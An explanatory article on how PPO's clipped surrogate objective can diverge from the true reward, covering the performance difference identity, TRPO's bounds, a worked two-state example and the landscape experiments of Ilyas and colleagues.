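# How PPO's surrogate objective can diverge from the true reward when samples are few

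## What does PPO maximise, and how does that differ from the reward?

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), a paper from OpenAI, introduced it as a simpler successor to trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Both algorithms adjust a policy directly by following an estimated gradient. According to a spring 2026 lecture at the University of Washington, most deep reinforcement learning uses this family of algorithms.

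PPO is meant to find a policy with a high expected reward, but each update maximises a different function, the surrogate objective, which PPO builds from a small batch of recent experience. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas et al., 2018) compared the two functions around partly trained agents and found that they often disagree.

### The reward and its gradient

At each time step the learning program, or agent, receives a state s and picks an action a. For a simulated robot, the state lists the positions and velocities of the body parts, and the action sets the torques at the joints. The environment, here a physics simulator, then returns a reward r and the next state. The agent picks actions using a policy π(a | s; θ), which gives the probability of action a in state s and has adjustable parameters θ. In the 2018 study the policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of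 64 units. For Hopper, a one-legged robot with about a dozen state variables and three motors, this network has roughly 5,000 parameters. The network outputs the centre of a bell curve for each torque, and the agent draws the torque at random from that curve. This randomness lets the agent try different actions in the same state and find out which work better.

A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from a starting state to the end of an episode, for instance until the robot falls over. The true reward of a policy is its average total over trajectories:

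J(θ) = E[ r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … ]

Training normally uses the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, the value in the 2018 study, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, treat the discount as an estimation tool rather than part of the goal. It reduces the noise from distant rewards but adds some bias.

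J has no formula that one could differentiate directly, because it depends on the simulator as well as on the policy. The policy gradient gets round this:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Ψₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

The factor ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more probable, and Ψₜ is a weight. The simplest weight is the total reward of the trajectory. This gives the right gradient on average, but a very noisy one, because every action is weighted by the rewards that came both before and after it.

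A baseline reduces the noise. One can subtract from the weight any number that depends only on the state and leave the average gradient unchanged: the action probabilities in a state sum to one, so a push that is equal for all of them cancels out. The usual baseline is the value V(s), the expected future reward from state s under the current policy. Since V is unknown, a second neural network, the value network, learns to predict it. Subtracting the baseline leaves the advantage,

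A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the expected future reward after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A positive advantage marks an action that is better than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Generalised advantage estimation, the method that Schulman and colleagues analysed in 2015, estimates the advantage by adding up the value network's one-step prediction errors, rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), with weights that shrink by a factor γλ at each later step. At λ = 1 the estimate rests on the observed rewards and is noisy, at λ = 0 it leans on the value network and takes over its errors, and the 2018 study used λ = 0.95.

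### The surrogate

After a single gradient step the policy has changed, and the formula above strictly calls for new data. That makes plain policy-gradient methods expensive. PPO takes many steps on the same batch, and for this it needs an objective that old data can support. Let θ_old be the parameters that collected the batch. The probability ratio for time step t is

ρₜ(θ) = π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) / π(aₜ | sₜ; θ_old).

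If the old policy took an action with probability 0.20 and the new one would take it with probability 0.25, the ratio is 1.25. (For torques, which vary continuously, probability densities take the place of probabilities.) The unclipped surrogate is the mean of ratio times estimated advantage over the N stored steps:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σₜ ρₜ(θ) Âₜ

The probability ratio corrects for how much more or less often the new policy would take the sampled actions, but not for the different states it would visit. The batch contains only states that the old policy reached.

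At θ = θ_old every ratio equals 1, and the gradient of L is exactly the policy-gradient estimate from the batch. So if the estimates are good, L and J rise together at the starting point, and an improvement bound limits how far they can diverge as the policy moves away. But the value of L does not measure performance, because at θ_old it is the average estimated advantage, which is near zero when the value network is accurate, whether the robot runs well or falls at once. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, from its introductory course, makes the same point about the simpler policy-gradient "loss", whose gradient is correct only at the current parameters and with data from those parameters.

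Maximising L without limiting the ratio works badly. A sample's contribution to L keeps growing with the ratio if its advantage is positive, and is highest at a ratio of zero if its advantage is negative. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues trained policies on seven simulated robot tasks and scaled the scores so that 0 was a random policy and 1 the best result on each task. The unclipped surrogate averaged −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task, while the clipped version with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82.

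The clipped surrogate is

L_clip(θ) = (1/N) Σₜ min( ρₜ Âₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ ).

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε by 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε by 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2 the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, shows that each term reduces to min(ρA, A + ε|A|), which is easier to read: a ceiling on what one sample can contribute, and no floor. Some values for an advantage of +2 and of −2:

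| Ratio | Term for a good action (Â = +2) | Term for a bad action (Â = −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0, still rises with the ratio | −1.6, flat |
| 1.0 | 2.0, rises with the ratio | −2.0, rises as the ratio falls |
| 1.5 | 2.4, flat | −3.0, rises as the ratio falls |

Raising the good action's probability increases its term until the ratio reaches 1.2, and lowering the bad action's probability increases its term until the ratio reaches 0.8. Beyond those limits, the terms stay constant. The min matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. Suppose gradient steps on other samples have halved the probability of the good action. Clipping alone would hold its term at 1.6, where the gradient is zero, so this sample could not correct the drop. The min selects the unclipped value of 1.0 instead, which has a nonzero gradient, so the next gradient step pushes the probability back up.

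The clipped surrogate never exceeds the unclipped surrogate, because it takes the minimum of the unclipped term and a clipped version of it. Schulman and colleagues' derivation therefore shows that it is a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate, not on the performance of the policy, as their introduction describes it. The unclipped surrogate can itself overestimate a step's effect on the reward.

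Nor does clipping confine the policy to the range. As Liu notes, for a positive advantage any ratio above 1 + ε scores as well as 1 + ε itself, so the term exerts no pull back. All samples share one network, and a step that helps one sample shifts the ratios of the rest. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, the documentation for its teaching code, therefore adds an early stop: the code takes no more gradient steps on a batch once the new policy's average KL divergence from the old one passes a threshold. (KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.)

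### One update, step by step

With the settings that Ilyas and colleagues used, an iteration of PPO goes as follows.

1. Run the policy with parameters θ_old for 2,048 time steps and store the states, actions, rewards and action probabilities. Each stored step is one state-action pair, the unit for batch sizes from here on.
2. Estimate the advantage of every pair with the value network, using γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95.
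3. Climb the clipped surrogate by gradient ascent, with ε = 0.2, for ten passes over the 2,048 pairs. With minibatches of 64 pairs, the size in the original PPO paper, this makes 32 gradient steps per pass and 320 in all.
4. Fit the value network to the returns in the batch.
5. Make the new parameters θ_old, throw the batch away and begin again.

The clip has no effect at the start of the third step, because all the ratios equal 1. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that the first gradient step is therefore the same as a step on the unclipped surrogate. Clipping begins to matter as the ratios move away from 1.

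A run of one million time steps, the length used in the original robot experiments, contains about 490 such iterations. If the robot stays upright for 1,000 steps, a common limit on episode length, a batch of 2,048 steps holds only two complete episodes. The procedure also doesn't test the new policy before adopting it. The rewards in the batch give a rough estimate of J at θ_old, and the next estimate comes only after all 320 gradient steps, at the parameters they produced.

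*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO two years before PPO. TRPO maximises the unclipped surrogate while keeping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, over the states in the batch, at or below a constant δ. This limit is meant to keep the new policy within a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the old one for the surrogate to be a reliable guide. To find a step, TRPO uses a linear approximation of the surrogate and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence, solves for the best direction with the conjugate gradient algorithm (an iterative method for large systems of linear equations), and moves as far in that direction as the limit allows. A line search then shortens the step until the surrogate improves and the KL limit holds, with both computed without these approximations. Both checks use the stored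 batch, so TRPO also accepts its steps without measuring J. The original experiments set δ to 0.01 and collected a million time steps per iteration for the hopping and walking robots. Ilyas and colleagues set δ between 0.04 and 0.13 and collected 2,048 time steps per iteration, about 1/500 as many.

### Plotting the two functions

J and the surrogate each have a value at every setting of the parameters, and an objective's landscape is a plot of that value over parameter space. With thousands of parameters a full plot is impossible, so researchers take the current policy as the origin, choose one or two directions, and plot the value at points along them. Ilyas and colleagues used the step direction, which is the parameter change the algorithm had computed for its next update, and a random direction for comparison.

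Plotting the surrogate takes little compute and doesn't require running the simulator. For each point on the plot, one feeds the stored states through the altered network, divides the new probabilities of the stored actions by the old ones, and averages. The result is exact for a given batch, but a different batch would give a different surrogate.

The same batch can't be used to estimate the true reward of an altered policy reliably, because that policy visits states the old one never reached. In principle one could reweight whole trajectories instead of single actions by multiplying the ratios of all their steps, but a ratio of only 1.02 at each of 1,000 steps multiplies to about 400 million, so one or two trajectories would dominate the estimate. Each point on the grid therefore needs fresh runs of its own policy. A grid of 20 by 20 points with 2,048 time steps at each would take over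 800,000 steps, nearly as many as an entire training run, and each value would still be an average over a handful of episodes. PPO uses a surrogate to avoid this much sampling. Because measuring the true reward requires new runs, ordinary training gives no sign of a disagreement between the two functions until the new policy has been running for a while.

In the 2018 study, PPO rescaled and clipped the rewards before computing advantages, as standard implementations do. The surrogate and reward landscapes therefore have different units, so one can compare only where they rise and fall.

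### A surrogate gap is not a badly specified reward

A better-known mismatch in reinforcement learning is between the reward that designers write down and the behaviour they want. The robot tasks give mild examples. The reward for Hopper in the TRPO experiments included a bonus for every step on which the robot had not fallen, so a policy could earn a respectable score by standing still. For the walking robot, Schulman and colleagues added a penalty for hard foot impacts because they wanted a smooth walk rather than a hopping gait. In such cases the fault is in J, so an optimiser that maximised J perfectly would still produce the unwanted behaviour, probably sooner.

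A surrogate gap is a difference between J and the function that PPO maximises in its place. Even if the designers wrote exactly the reward they meant, an update can raise the surrogate while the robot collects less of that reward than before. More data per update can narrow this gap but cannot repair a badly written reward. "True reward" here means only the score that the environment gives, whether or not that score is worth maximising.

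## When does raising the surrogate raise the reward?

The difference in expected reward between any two policies can be written as an exact formula. The surrogate is the same formula, except that it uses the distribution of states visited by the old policy instead of the new one, so it can be estimated from data already collected. If the error from this substitution is smaller than the gain in the surrogate, the reward also rises. Kakade and Langford (2002) proved the formula in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* and used it to develop conservative policy iteration, the algorithm from which TRPO and PPO take their surrogate.

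### The performance difference identity

Let π be the old policy, π′ a new one, and A the advantage under the old policy. Then

J(π′) − J(π) = E[ A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where the average runs over trajectories that the new policy generates. To find out how much better the new policy is, one runs it and scores each of its actions against the old policy's average behaviour in the same state.

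The proof is short. The advantage of an action is the average of r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state and V the old policy's value function. Substituting this into the sum gives

[r₀ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀)] + [γr₁ + γ²V(s₂) − γV(s₁)] + [γ²r₂ + γ³V(s₃) − γ²V(s₂)] + …

Every value term except V(s₀) appears once with each sign and cancels, leaving the discounted rewards minus V(s₀). The rewards average to J(π′) because the new policy collected them, and V(s₀) averages to J(π) because it is the old policy's expected reward from the start. The proof does not require the two policies to be similar. It also works with γ = 1 if episodes end, so the identity holds for the undiscounted true reward as well as the discounted return.

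Grouping the terms by state gives a more useful form:

J(π′) − J(π) = Σₛ d_π′(s) Σₐ π′(a | s) A(s, a)

Here d_π′(s) is the expected number of visits to state s under the new policy, with a visit at step t weighted by γᵗ. The inner sum is the new policy's average advantage in that state. If this average is zero or positive in every state, the new policy can't be worse than the old one. But the TRPO paper points out that estimation error typically leaves some states where the average advantage is negative. The outcome then depends on how often the new policy visits those states, which nobody knows before running it.

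### What the surrogate leaves out

The surrogate replaces the new policy's visits with the old policy's:

L(π′) = J(π) + Σₛ d_π(s) Σₐ π′(a | s) A(s, a)

A stored batch can estimate this, with the probability ratio correcting for the change in actions. PPO's batch average leaves out the constant J(π) and divides by the number of steps, but neither changes which policy maximizes it. The average also leaves out the weights γᵗ, so when γ is below 1, its gradient differs slightly from that of the discounted return, even at the old policy. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) examines this known bias.

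At π′ = π the two functions have the same value, because the old policy's average advantage over its own actions is zero in every state. They also have the same gradient there. A small change to the policy alters both the visits and the average advantages. The product rule multiplies the change in visits by the old policy's average advantages, which are all zero, so that change has no first-order effect. It multiplies the change in average advantages by the old visits, as in the surrogate. So a small enough step up the surrogate's gradient also raises the reward. Schulman and colleagues note that this agreement doesn't show how large the step can be.

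As the new policy moves further from the old one, it changes both how it acts in some states and how often it visits them. The surrogate omits the product of these two changes. *Taylor Expansion Policy Optimization* (Tang, Valko and Munos, 2020) shows this by expanding J(π′) − J(π) as a series. The first-order term is exactly the surrogate that TRPO and PPO use, and it contains the deviation of the probability ratio from 1 at a single time step. The second-order term multiplies the deviations at two different steps, the third-order term at three, and so on. The surrogate therefore includes the effect of changing each action on its own, with the old policy choosing the rest of the actions in the episode, but omits the effects of combining changes.

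Tang and colleagues warn that adding the higher-order terms can make the estimate noisier. PPO leaves them out, which keeps the error but reduces the noise. *The Cost of Mismatch* (2026) describes this as changing the optimisation target to a "frozen-distribution surrogate".

### A two-state example

In a very small task one can compute everything exactly. An episode starts in state 1. Left ends it with a reward of 0, and Right leads to state 2. There Left pays +1, Right pays −1, and either ends the episode. The policy has one parameter p, the probability of going Right, which applies in both states. There is no discounting. The agent reaches state 2 with probability p and on average collects (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p there, so

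J(p) = p(1 − 2p) = p − 2p².

Going Right is good in state 1 and bad in state 2. The best compromise is p = 0.25, with J = 0.125.

Suppose the old policy has p = 0.1. Its value is 0.8 in state 2 and 0.08 in state 1, which gives these advantages:

| State | Visits, old policy | Visits, new policy | Advantage of Left | Advantage of Right | New policy's average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.08 | +0.72 | 0.8(p − 0.1) |
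| 2 | 0.1 | p | +0.20 | −1.80 | −2(p − 0.1) |

The identity multiplies the last column by the new policy's visits:

J(p) = 0.08 + 0.8(p − 0.1) − 2p(p − 0.1)

Multiplying this out gives p − 2p² again. The surrogate uses the old visits, so the factor p in the last term becomes 0.1:

L(p) = 0.08 + 0.8(p − 0.1) − 0.2(p − 0.1) = 0.08 + 0.6(p − 0.1)

The surrogate L is a straight line that touches the curve J at p = 0.1, where both equal 0.08 and have slope 0.6. The difference, J − L, is −2(p − 0.1)². Only two decisions can combine in this task, so the second-order term in Tang and colleagues' series accounts for the whole difference. *Stale but Stable* (2026) derives an exact expression for the gap in undiscounted episodes of fixed length, using products of ratio deviations at one step and at later steps. For this task, the expression gives a gap of the same size, 2(p − 0.1)².

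Up to p = 0.25, the surrogate and the reward J both rise. Between 0.25 and 0.4, the reward falls but stays above its starting value. Beyond 0.4, the new policy is worse than the old one. At p = 0.9, the surrogate is 0.56 and J is −0.72. An optimiser that maximised the surrogate without limit would end at p = 1. That policy always goes Right twice and collects −1, the lowest possible reward.

These numbers involve no sampling error, so collecting more episodes from the old policy would not close the gap between the line and the curve. The gap arises because the surrogate uses the old policy's frequency of visiting state 2, and at p = 0.9 the new policy reaches that state nine times as often. With a small batch, the slope of the line would also be uncertain, since the old policy collects the −1 in only one episode out of a hundred.

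In this task, we can restore the missing factor. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (Siboni, 2026) shows that when only one history leads to each state, the ratio of new to old visits equals the product of the probability ratios of all earlier actions. For state 2, this is p/0.1. Text generation has the same structure, because each state is the text so far. Robot control usually doesn't, because many movements can lead to the same posture. In that case, the product is right only on average, and it is extremely noisy in long episodes.

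Siboni also measured the error on sequences of six symbols from a four-symbol vocabulary, few enough to enumerate completely. The reward depended only on the last symbol. When the new policy had a KL divergence of about 0.33 from the old one, the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the true gradient was 0.20, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The full correction removed this error but raised the mean squared error of a single-trajectory estimate from 0.30 to 2.90. A divergence of 0.33 is very large for one update. Schulman and colleagues reported about 0.02 for PPO's first update on Hopper. The low cosine is therefore evidence that the surrogate's gradient is inaccurate when the new policy is far from the old one, but it is weak evidence about an ordinary update.

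### How large a step the theory allows

Kakade and Langford gave the first guarantee. In each state, their new policy follows a candidate policy with probability α and the old policy otherwise. If the candidate has a positive average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, a small enough α improves the reward, but switching entirely to the candidate (α = 1) can make it much worse. They measure a policy's value as a discounted average reward per step. If the candidate's average advantage on this scale is a tenth of the largest possible reward and γ = 0.99, their formula sets α to only 0.00025, so the new policy follows the candidate for about one action in 4,000.

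In the TRPO paper, Schulman and colleagues extended the guarantee from mixtures to any pair of policies:

J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − C · KL_max, with C = 4γA_max / (1 − γ)²

KL_max is the largest KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, and A_max is the largest absolute advantage of any action. (The TRPO paper writes ε for A_max, the letter that PPO uses for its clipping range.)

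One proof in "Trust Region Policy Optimization" runs the old and new policies side by side, using shared random numbers so that in any given state they choose different actions with probability at most α.

1. In any state, the new policy's average advantage is at most 2αA_max in size, because only the cases where the policies choose different actions contribute.
2. The probability that the two runs have separated before step t is at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ. Until they separate they are in the same state, and swapping the visits makes no difference.
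3. The error at step t is therefore at most 4αA_max(1 − (1 − α)ᵗ). Adding this up over all steps with weights γᵗ gives at most 4γA_max α²/(1 − γ)², and α² is at most KL_max.

The error is quadratic in α because the policies must disagree twice, once to bring the new policy to a different state and again to make its average advantage there nonzero. The factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. It enters twice because a longer horizon gives errors more steps to add up and gives the two policies' runs more time to separate. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds the same quadratic growth for episodes of fixed length.

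If the advantages were exact, maximising the lower bound L(π′) − C · KL_max at each update would never reduce the reward. The bound equals J(π) at the old policy, so any policy with a higher bound also has a higher reward than the old one.

The bound is hard to use because C is so large. At γ = 0.99 it is 4 × 0.99/0.01², or 39,600 times A_max. For a step with a KL divergence of 0.01 in every state, the value that the TRPO experiments used as the limit on the average, the penalty is 396 times A_max. But such a step can raise the surrogate by at most about 14 times A_max, because the average advantage in a state is at most 0.14 times A_max and the discounted visits add up to 100. So the bound can't guarantee that any such step raises the true reward, even if it does. It can give that guarantee only if the largest divergence is below about 0.000013, some 800 times smaller. Schulman and colleagues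 wrote that the theoretical coefficient would make the steps "very small".

Later proofs tightened the bound but did not close this gap. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states a version with half the constant. Combining this version with a sharper inequality between α and the KL divergence reduces C to 9,900 times A_max, which still rules out every step with a divergence above about 0.0002. *Flow-DPPO* (2026), which concerns generative models with a fixed number of steps, adds a second bound that grows only linearly with the horizon and is tighter for large updates.

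*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) bounds the fall in reward using the average divergence over visited states, which TRPO limits, instead of the largest divergence in any state. For an exact TRPO step with limit δ, the reward falls by at most √(2δ) γε′/(1 − γ)², where ε′ is the largest absolute value of the new policy's average advantage in any state. With the commonly used settings δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1,400 times ε′. The performance difference identity alone limits the fall to ε′/(1 − γ), or 100 times ε′, so the theorem adds nothing to the identity at these settings.

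These are worst-case results, and most tasks are far from the worst case. In the two-state task, moving from p = 0.1 to p = 0.12 makes the surrogate overestimate the reward by 0.0008. The TRPO bound at γ = 0.99 allows for an error of about 142, although no episode in this task can have a total reward below −1. The bound assumes a horizon of about 100 steps, while this task ends after two. But Kakade and Langford report that one can construct a two-state task in which their own bound for mixtures is exact, so a much smaller penalty could not be safe for every task. Failing the test is also not evidence that an update is harmful. *FERPO* (2026) notes, for a related bound, that a small KL divergence does not imply improvement and that an update that fails the condition may still be a good one.

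TRPO therefore keeps the form of the theory but drops its constant, replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on divergence. It limits the average divergence across states instead of the largest, because a separate constraint for every state would be impractical. The derivation also ignores errors in the estimated advantages. Support for the fixed limit comes from the TRPO paper's experiments, where TRPO solved all four tasks. A method with a fixed penalty coefficient, tuned for the best final score, learned the two easier tasks but never made the hopping and walking robots move forward. Limiting the largest divergence was feasible in these tests only on cart-pole, a pole-balancing task, where it led to somewhat slower learning than limiting the average.

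### Clipping in the two-state task

PPO replaces the limit on the KL divergence with the clipped surrogate. We can also compute this surrogate exactly in the two-state task, with the old policy at p = 0.1 and a clipping range of 0.2.

The probability ratio for Right is p/0.1, which reaches 1.2 at p = 0.12. Beyond that point, clipping keeps the term for going Right in state 1, the main source of the surrogate's gain, constant. Going Right in state 2 has a negative advantage, so clipping does not limit its term, which keeps falling. The clipped surrogate's slope changes from +0.6 to −0.12, so it peaks at p = 0.12. The reward there is 0.0912, up from 0.08.

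| p | True reward J | Unclipped surrogate | Clipped surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0.12 | 0.091 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.170 | 0.076 |
| 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.260 | 0.049 |
| 0.90 | −0.720 | 0.560 | −0.051 |

In this example, if the optimiser stops at the clipped surrogate's peak, clipping keeps the policy well short of 0.4, where the reward drops below its starting value. The policy also misses most of the possible gain, since the best policy is at 0.25. The last row shows that the clipped surrogate is not a lower bound on the reward.

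An optimiser can overshoot the peak. The slope at the first gradient step is 0.6 whatever the clipping range, so plain gradient ascent with a learning rate of 1 would jump to p = 0.7, where J is −0.28. Clipping defines no formal trust region, as *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes, although a separate theory gives it improvement guarantees.

Even an optimiser that always stops at the clipped surrogate's peak does not raise the reward at every update. Suppose each update starts from the previous peak, with exact advantages for the new policy. The first five updates each multiply p by 1.2 and bring it to 0.249, almost the optimum. The surrogate's slope there, 1 − 4p, is still positive at about 0.005, so the clipped surrogate again peaks at the edge of the clipping range, at p = 0.299. This sixth update raises the surrogate slightly but lowers the reward from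 0.125 to 0.120. The seventh brings p back to 0.239, and later updates keep moving it back and forth across the optimum, because the surrogate flattens near the optimum but the clipping range does not narrow. In this task the loss is small and the next update recovers most of it.

The conflict arises because both states share one parameter. If each state had its own probability of Right, an update could raise it in state 1 and lower it in state 2. The average advantage would then be positive in both states, and by the identity the reward would rise. The parameters of a neural network also affect many states at once, even though there are thousands of them.

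The PPO paper plots several surrogates along the path from the initial policy to the policy after the first update on Hopper, a robot control task. The clipped surrogate is highest at the updated policy. The plot does not include the true reward, so it cannot show whether the reward peaked at the same point.

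## What did the 2018 landscape plots show?

In the landscape plots of *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, the surrogate and the true reward roughly agree early in training. Later, with ordinary batch sizes, moving the policy in a direction that raises the surrogate often lowers the true reward. Far larger batches restore much of the agreement for TRPO, but PPO's steps still lead to lower true reward.

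### The experiment

Ilyas and colleagues trained agents on three tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: Hopper, Walker2d (a two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane) and Humanoid (a three-dimensional figure with arms and legs). Humanoid is the hardest. Its state has 376 variables and its policy sets 17 torques, so even the study's small network has about 29,000 parameters for this task.

At several points in training, they took the current policy θ, let the algorithm compute its next update, and evaluated altered policies of the form

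θ′ = θ + x·ĝ + y·z.

Here ĝ is the computed step and z is a random vector. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients (Part 3)*, a blog post on the experiment, gives this formula. The policy at x = 1 and y = 0 is the one the algorithm would adopt next. The random vector has length 2, typically about ten times the length of the step. The random axis runs from 0 to 3, so its far end is about 30 step lengths from the current policy.

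The blog post gives z as a standard normal vector and leaves out the scaling. With 29,000 parameters, such a vector has a length of about 170, so anyone repeating the experiment from the formula alone would explore a very different region.

The random direction serves as a baseline. In so many dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so a random vector of length 2 typically moves the policy only about 0.01 along the computed step, or 5 per cent of one update. If the update is effective, the reward should therefore rise faster along the computed step than along the random vector, even though one unit of the random axis covers ten times the distance.

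Ilyas and colleagues computed the algorithm's step from either about 2,000 state-action pairs, as in ordinary training, or a million. When they compared the true reward with the surrogate, they always used a million pairs to measure the reward at each plotted point. Each point on these reward plots therefore took roughly as much simulation as a complete training run.

The appendix has six figures, one for each combination of algorithm and task, and each figure covers four checkpoints. These appear to be the untrained policy and iterations 150, 300 and 450, which the study also used for its gradient measurements. Each checkpoint has four plots, which show the surrogate and the true reward for both the step from 2,000 pairs and the step from a million.

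### The measured reward is jagged when samples are few

In a separate set of plots, Ilyas and colleagues varied the number of state-action pairs used to estimate the reward at each point. For a TRPO agent on Humanoid at iteration 150, the reward landscape looks jagged with 2,000 pairs per point, smoother with 20,000, and fairly even with 100,000.

The jaggedness comes from averaging over too few episodes. Each point has its own fresh sample, so two neighbouring policies of almost equal quality can get quite different scores by chance. The number of independent samples is closer to the number of episodes than to the number of pairs, because all the steps of an episode depend on one another. These are the approximate numbers of Humanoid episodes behind each point:

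| Checkpoint | PPO, 2,000 pairs | PPO, 100,000 pairs | TRPO, 2,000 pairs | TRPO, 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 73 | 3,911 | 61 | 3,131 |
| Second | 19 | 1,062 | 21 | 1,187 |
| Third | 17 | 990 | 20 | 1,102 |
| Fourth | 16 | 938 | 16 | 979 |

An untrained Humanoid falls after about 30 steps and a trained one after about 100, so a fixed number of state-action pairs contains fewer episodes as the agent improves. The reward estimate is then based on less independent evidence at a stage when further gains are harder to find.

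A rough calculation shows how noise can hide the shape of the landscape. Suppose the total reward of an episode has a standard deviation of 100 points. The standard error of the average is then 23 points over 19 episodes, 3 points over 1,062 episodes, and 1 point over the roughly ten thousand episodes in a million pairs. For PPO on Humanoid at the second checkpoint, with the step from a million pairs, the labels on the reward axis run only from 460 to 480. An error of 23 points is larger than that range and would hide the landscape's shape.

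Ilyas and colleagues conclude that at ordinary sample sizes one cannot tell good points in the reward landscape from bad ones, although the underlying landscape is well behaved. They suggest that, because the underlying landscape is smooth, optimising the reward directly might be viable with enough samples. PPO does not directly optimise the jagged landscape estimated from few samples, but the plots explain why an agent in ordinary training could not easily check whether its last update had helped.

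These plots cover only Humanoid, and a surface that looks even on a grid could still drop sharply between the grid points. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, a later study of continuous control, found regions where a single update can lead to a wide range of returns.

### Early agreement and later reversal

Around an untrained policy, the surrogate and the true reward rise in roughly the same directions, for both algorithms and both update batch sizes. In the PPO example in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients (Part 3)*, the reward of a randomly initialised policy rises much faster along the update step than along the random vector. PPO's first updates therefore behave as the theory predicts.

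At later checkpoints, with steps computed from 2,000 pairs, the surrogate becomes a much poorer guide to the true reward. Ilyas and colleagues "often observe" directions in which the surrogate increases and the true reward decreases, and they point to plots for both TRPO and PPO. The reward at each point in these plots is still estimated from a million pairs, so noise in measuring it is unlikely to explain a clear downward slope. Noise in the 2,000 pairs that determined the step could still explain it.

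The blog post describes the same pattern more mildly. The reward along the step "plateaus (or in some cases decreases!)", and a gain in the surrogate does not always bring a similar gain in the reward. The update is wasted if the reward plateaus and harmful if it decreases.

Slow, successful training would also look like a plateau at this scale. For PPO on Humanoid with the step computed from a million pairs, the reward axis runs from 460 to 480 at the second checkpoint and from 530 to 600 at the third. If these are iterations 150 and 300 of the same run, the reward rose by about 95 points in 150 updates, or 0.6 points per update. A gain of 0.6 is too small to see on an axis 70 points high, and it is smaller than the standard error of 1 point in the rough calculation for a million pairs. A flat line along the step is therefore weak evidence against an update, while a visible fall is much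 stronger evidence because it is many times larger than the average gain.

### A million pairs per update

With a million pairs per update, TRPO's step direction matches the true reward much more closely than with fewer pairs. For PPO at the same sample size, Ilyas and colleagues "consistently observe" landscapes in which the step direction leads to lower true reward.

| | Early in training | Later, step from 2,000 pairs | Later, step from a million pairs |
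|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Rough agreement | Surrogate often misleading | Much closer agreement |
| PPO | Rough agreement | Surrogate often misleading | Step still leads to lower reward |

Scarce data therefore cannot be the whole explanation for PPO. If sampling noise alone sent its steps in the wrong direction, 500 times as much data should have corrected most of them. Ilyas and colleagues note that they can estimate the true gradient fairly well at this batch size. They suggest that the surrogate "might not be an accurate proxy" for the reward even when the estimate of it is accurate enough.

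When data are plentiful, TRPO's steps mostly point toward higher true reward, so the surrogate's reliance on states from the old policy does not seem to turn steps toward lower reward on these tasks, at least over the length of a TRPO step. The problem with PPO's large-batch steps probably has more to do with how PPO optimizes its surrogate, how far it moves, or how it processes rewards.

The plotted direction also means something different for TRPO and PPO. With accurate advantages, the theory guarantees agreement between the surrogate and the true reward only for short steps based on the surrogate's initial gradient. TRPO computes one direction from this gradient and moves along it. PPO takes many gradient steps, each from a new position, and its plotted direction is the straight line from the first position to the last. That line need not point along the initial gradient, so a fall in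 reward along it does not contradict the theory.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of PPO's clipped objective, because other differences between PPO and TRPO might contribute to the contrast. In the study's settings, only PPO rescaled and clipped its rewards. It also used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, in place of TRPO's single constrained step.

### Did the larger batch also mean more gradient steps?

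TRPO's KL limit bounds its step regardless of how many pairs the batch contains. With PPO, the number of gradient steps can grow with the batch. Ten passes over a million pairs in minibatches of 64 take 156,250 gradient steps, compared with 320 in an ordinary update. Enlarging the minibatches to 31,250 pairs would keep the number at 320, with 32 minibatches per pass.

Ilyas and colleagues list ten passes per iteration and a learning rate for each task, but they don't give the minibatch size or the number of gradient steps for the large-batch updates. If PPO took 320 steps on larger minibatches, the experiment would change little besides the quality of the data. If it took 156,250 steps, it would also have far more opportunity to move away from the old policy, since clipping does not keep the policy inside the clipping range. Lower reward could then result from overshooting, and the surrogate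 might still be a good guide close to the old policy.

In their conclusion, Ilyas and colleagues report that better gradient estimates can require lower learning rates and can lead to degenerate behaviour. This is the study's one hint that batch size and step size interact, and they do not connect it to the landscape plots.

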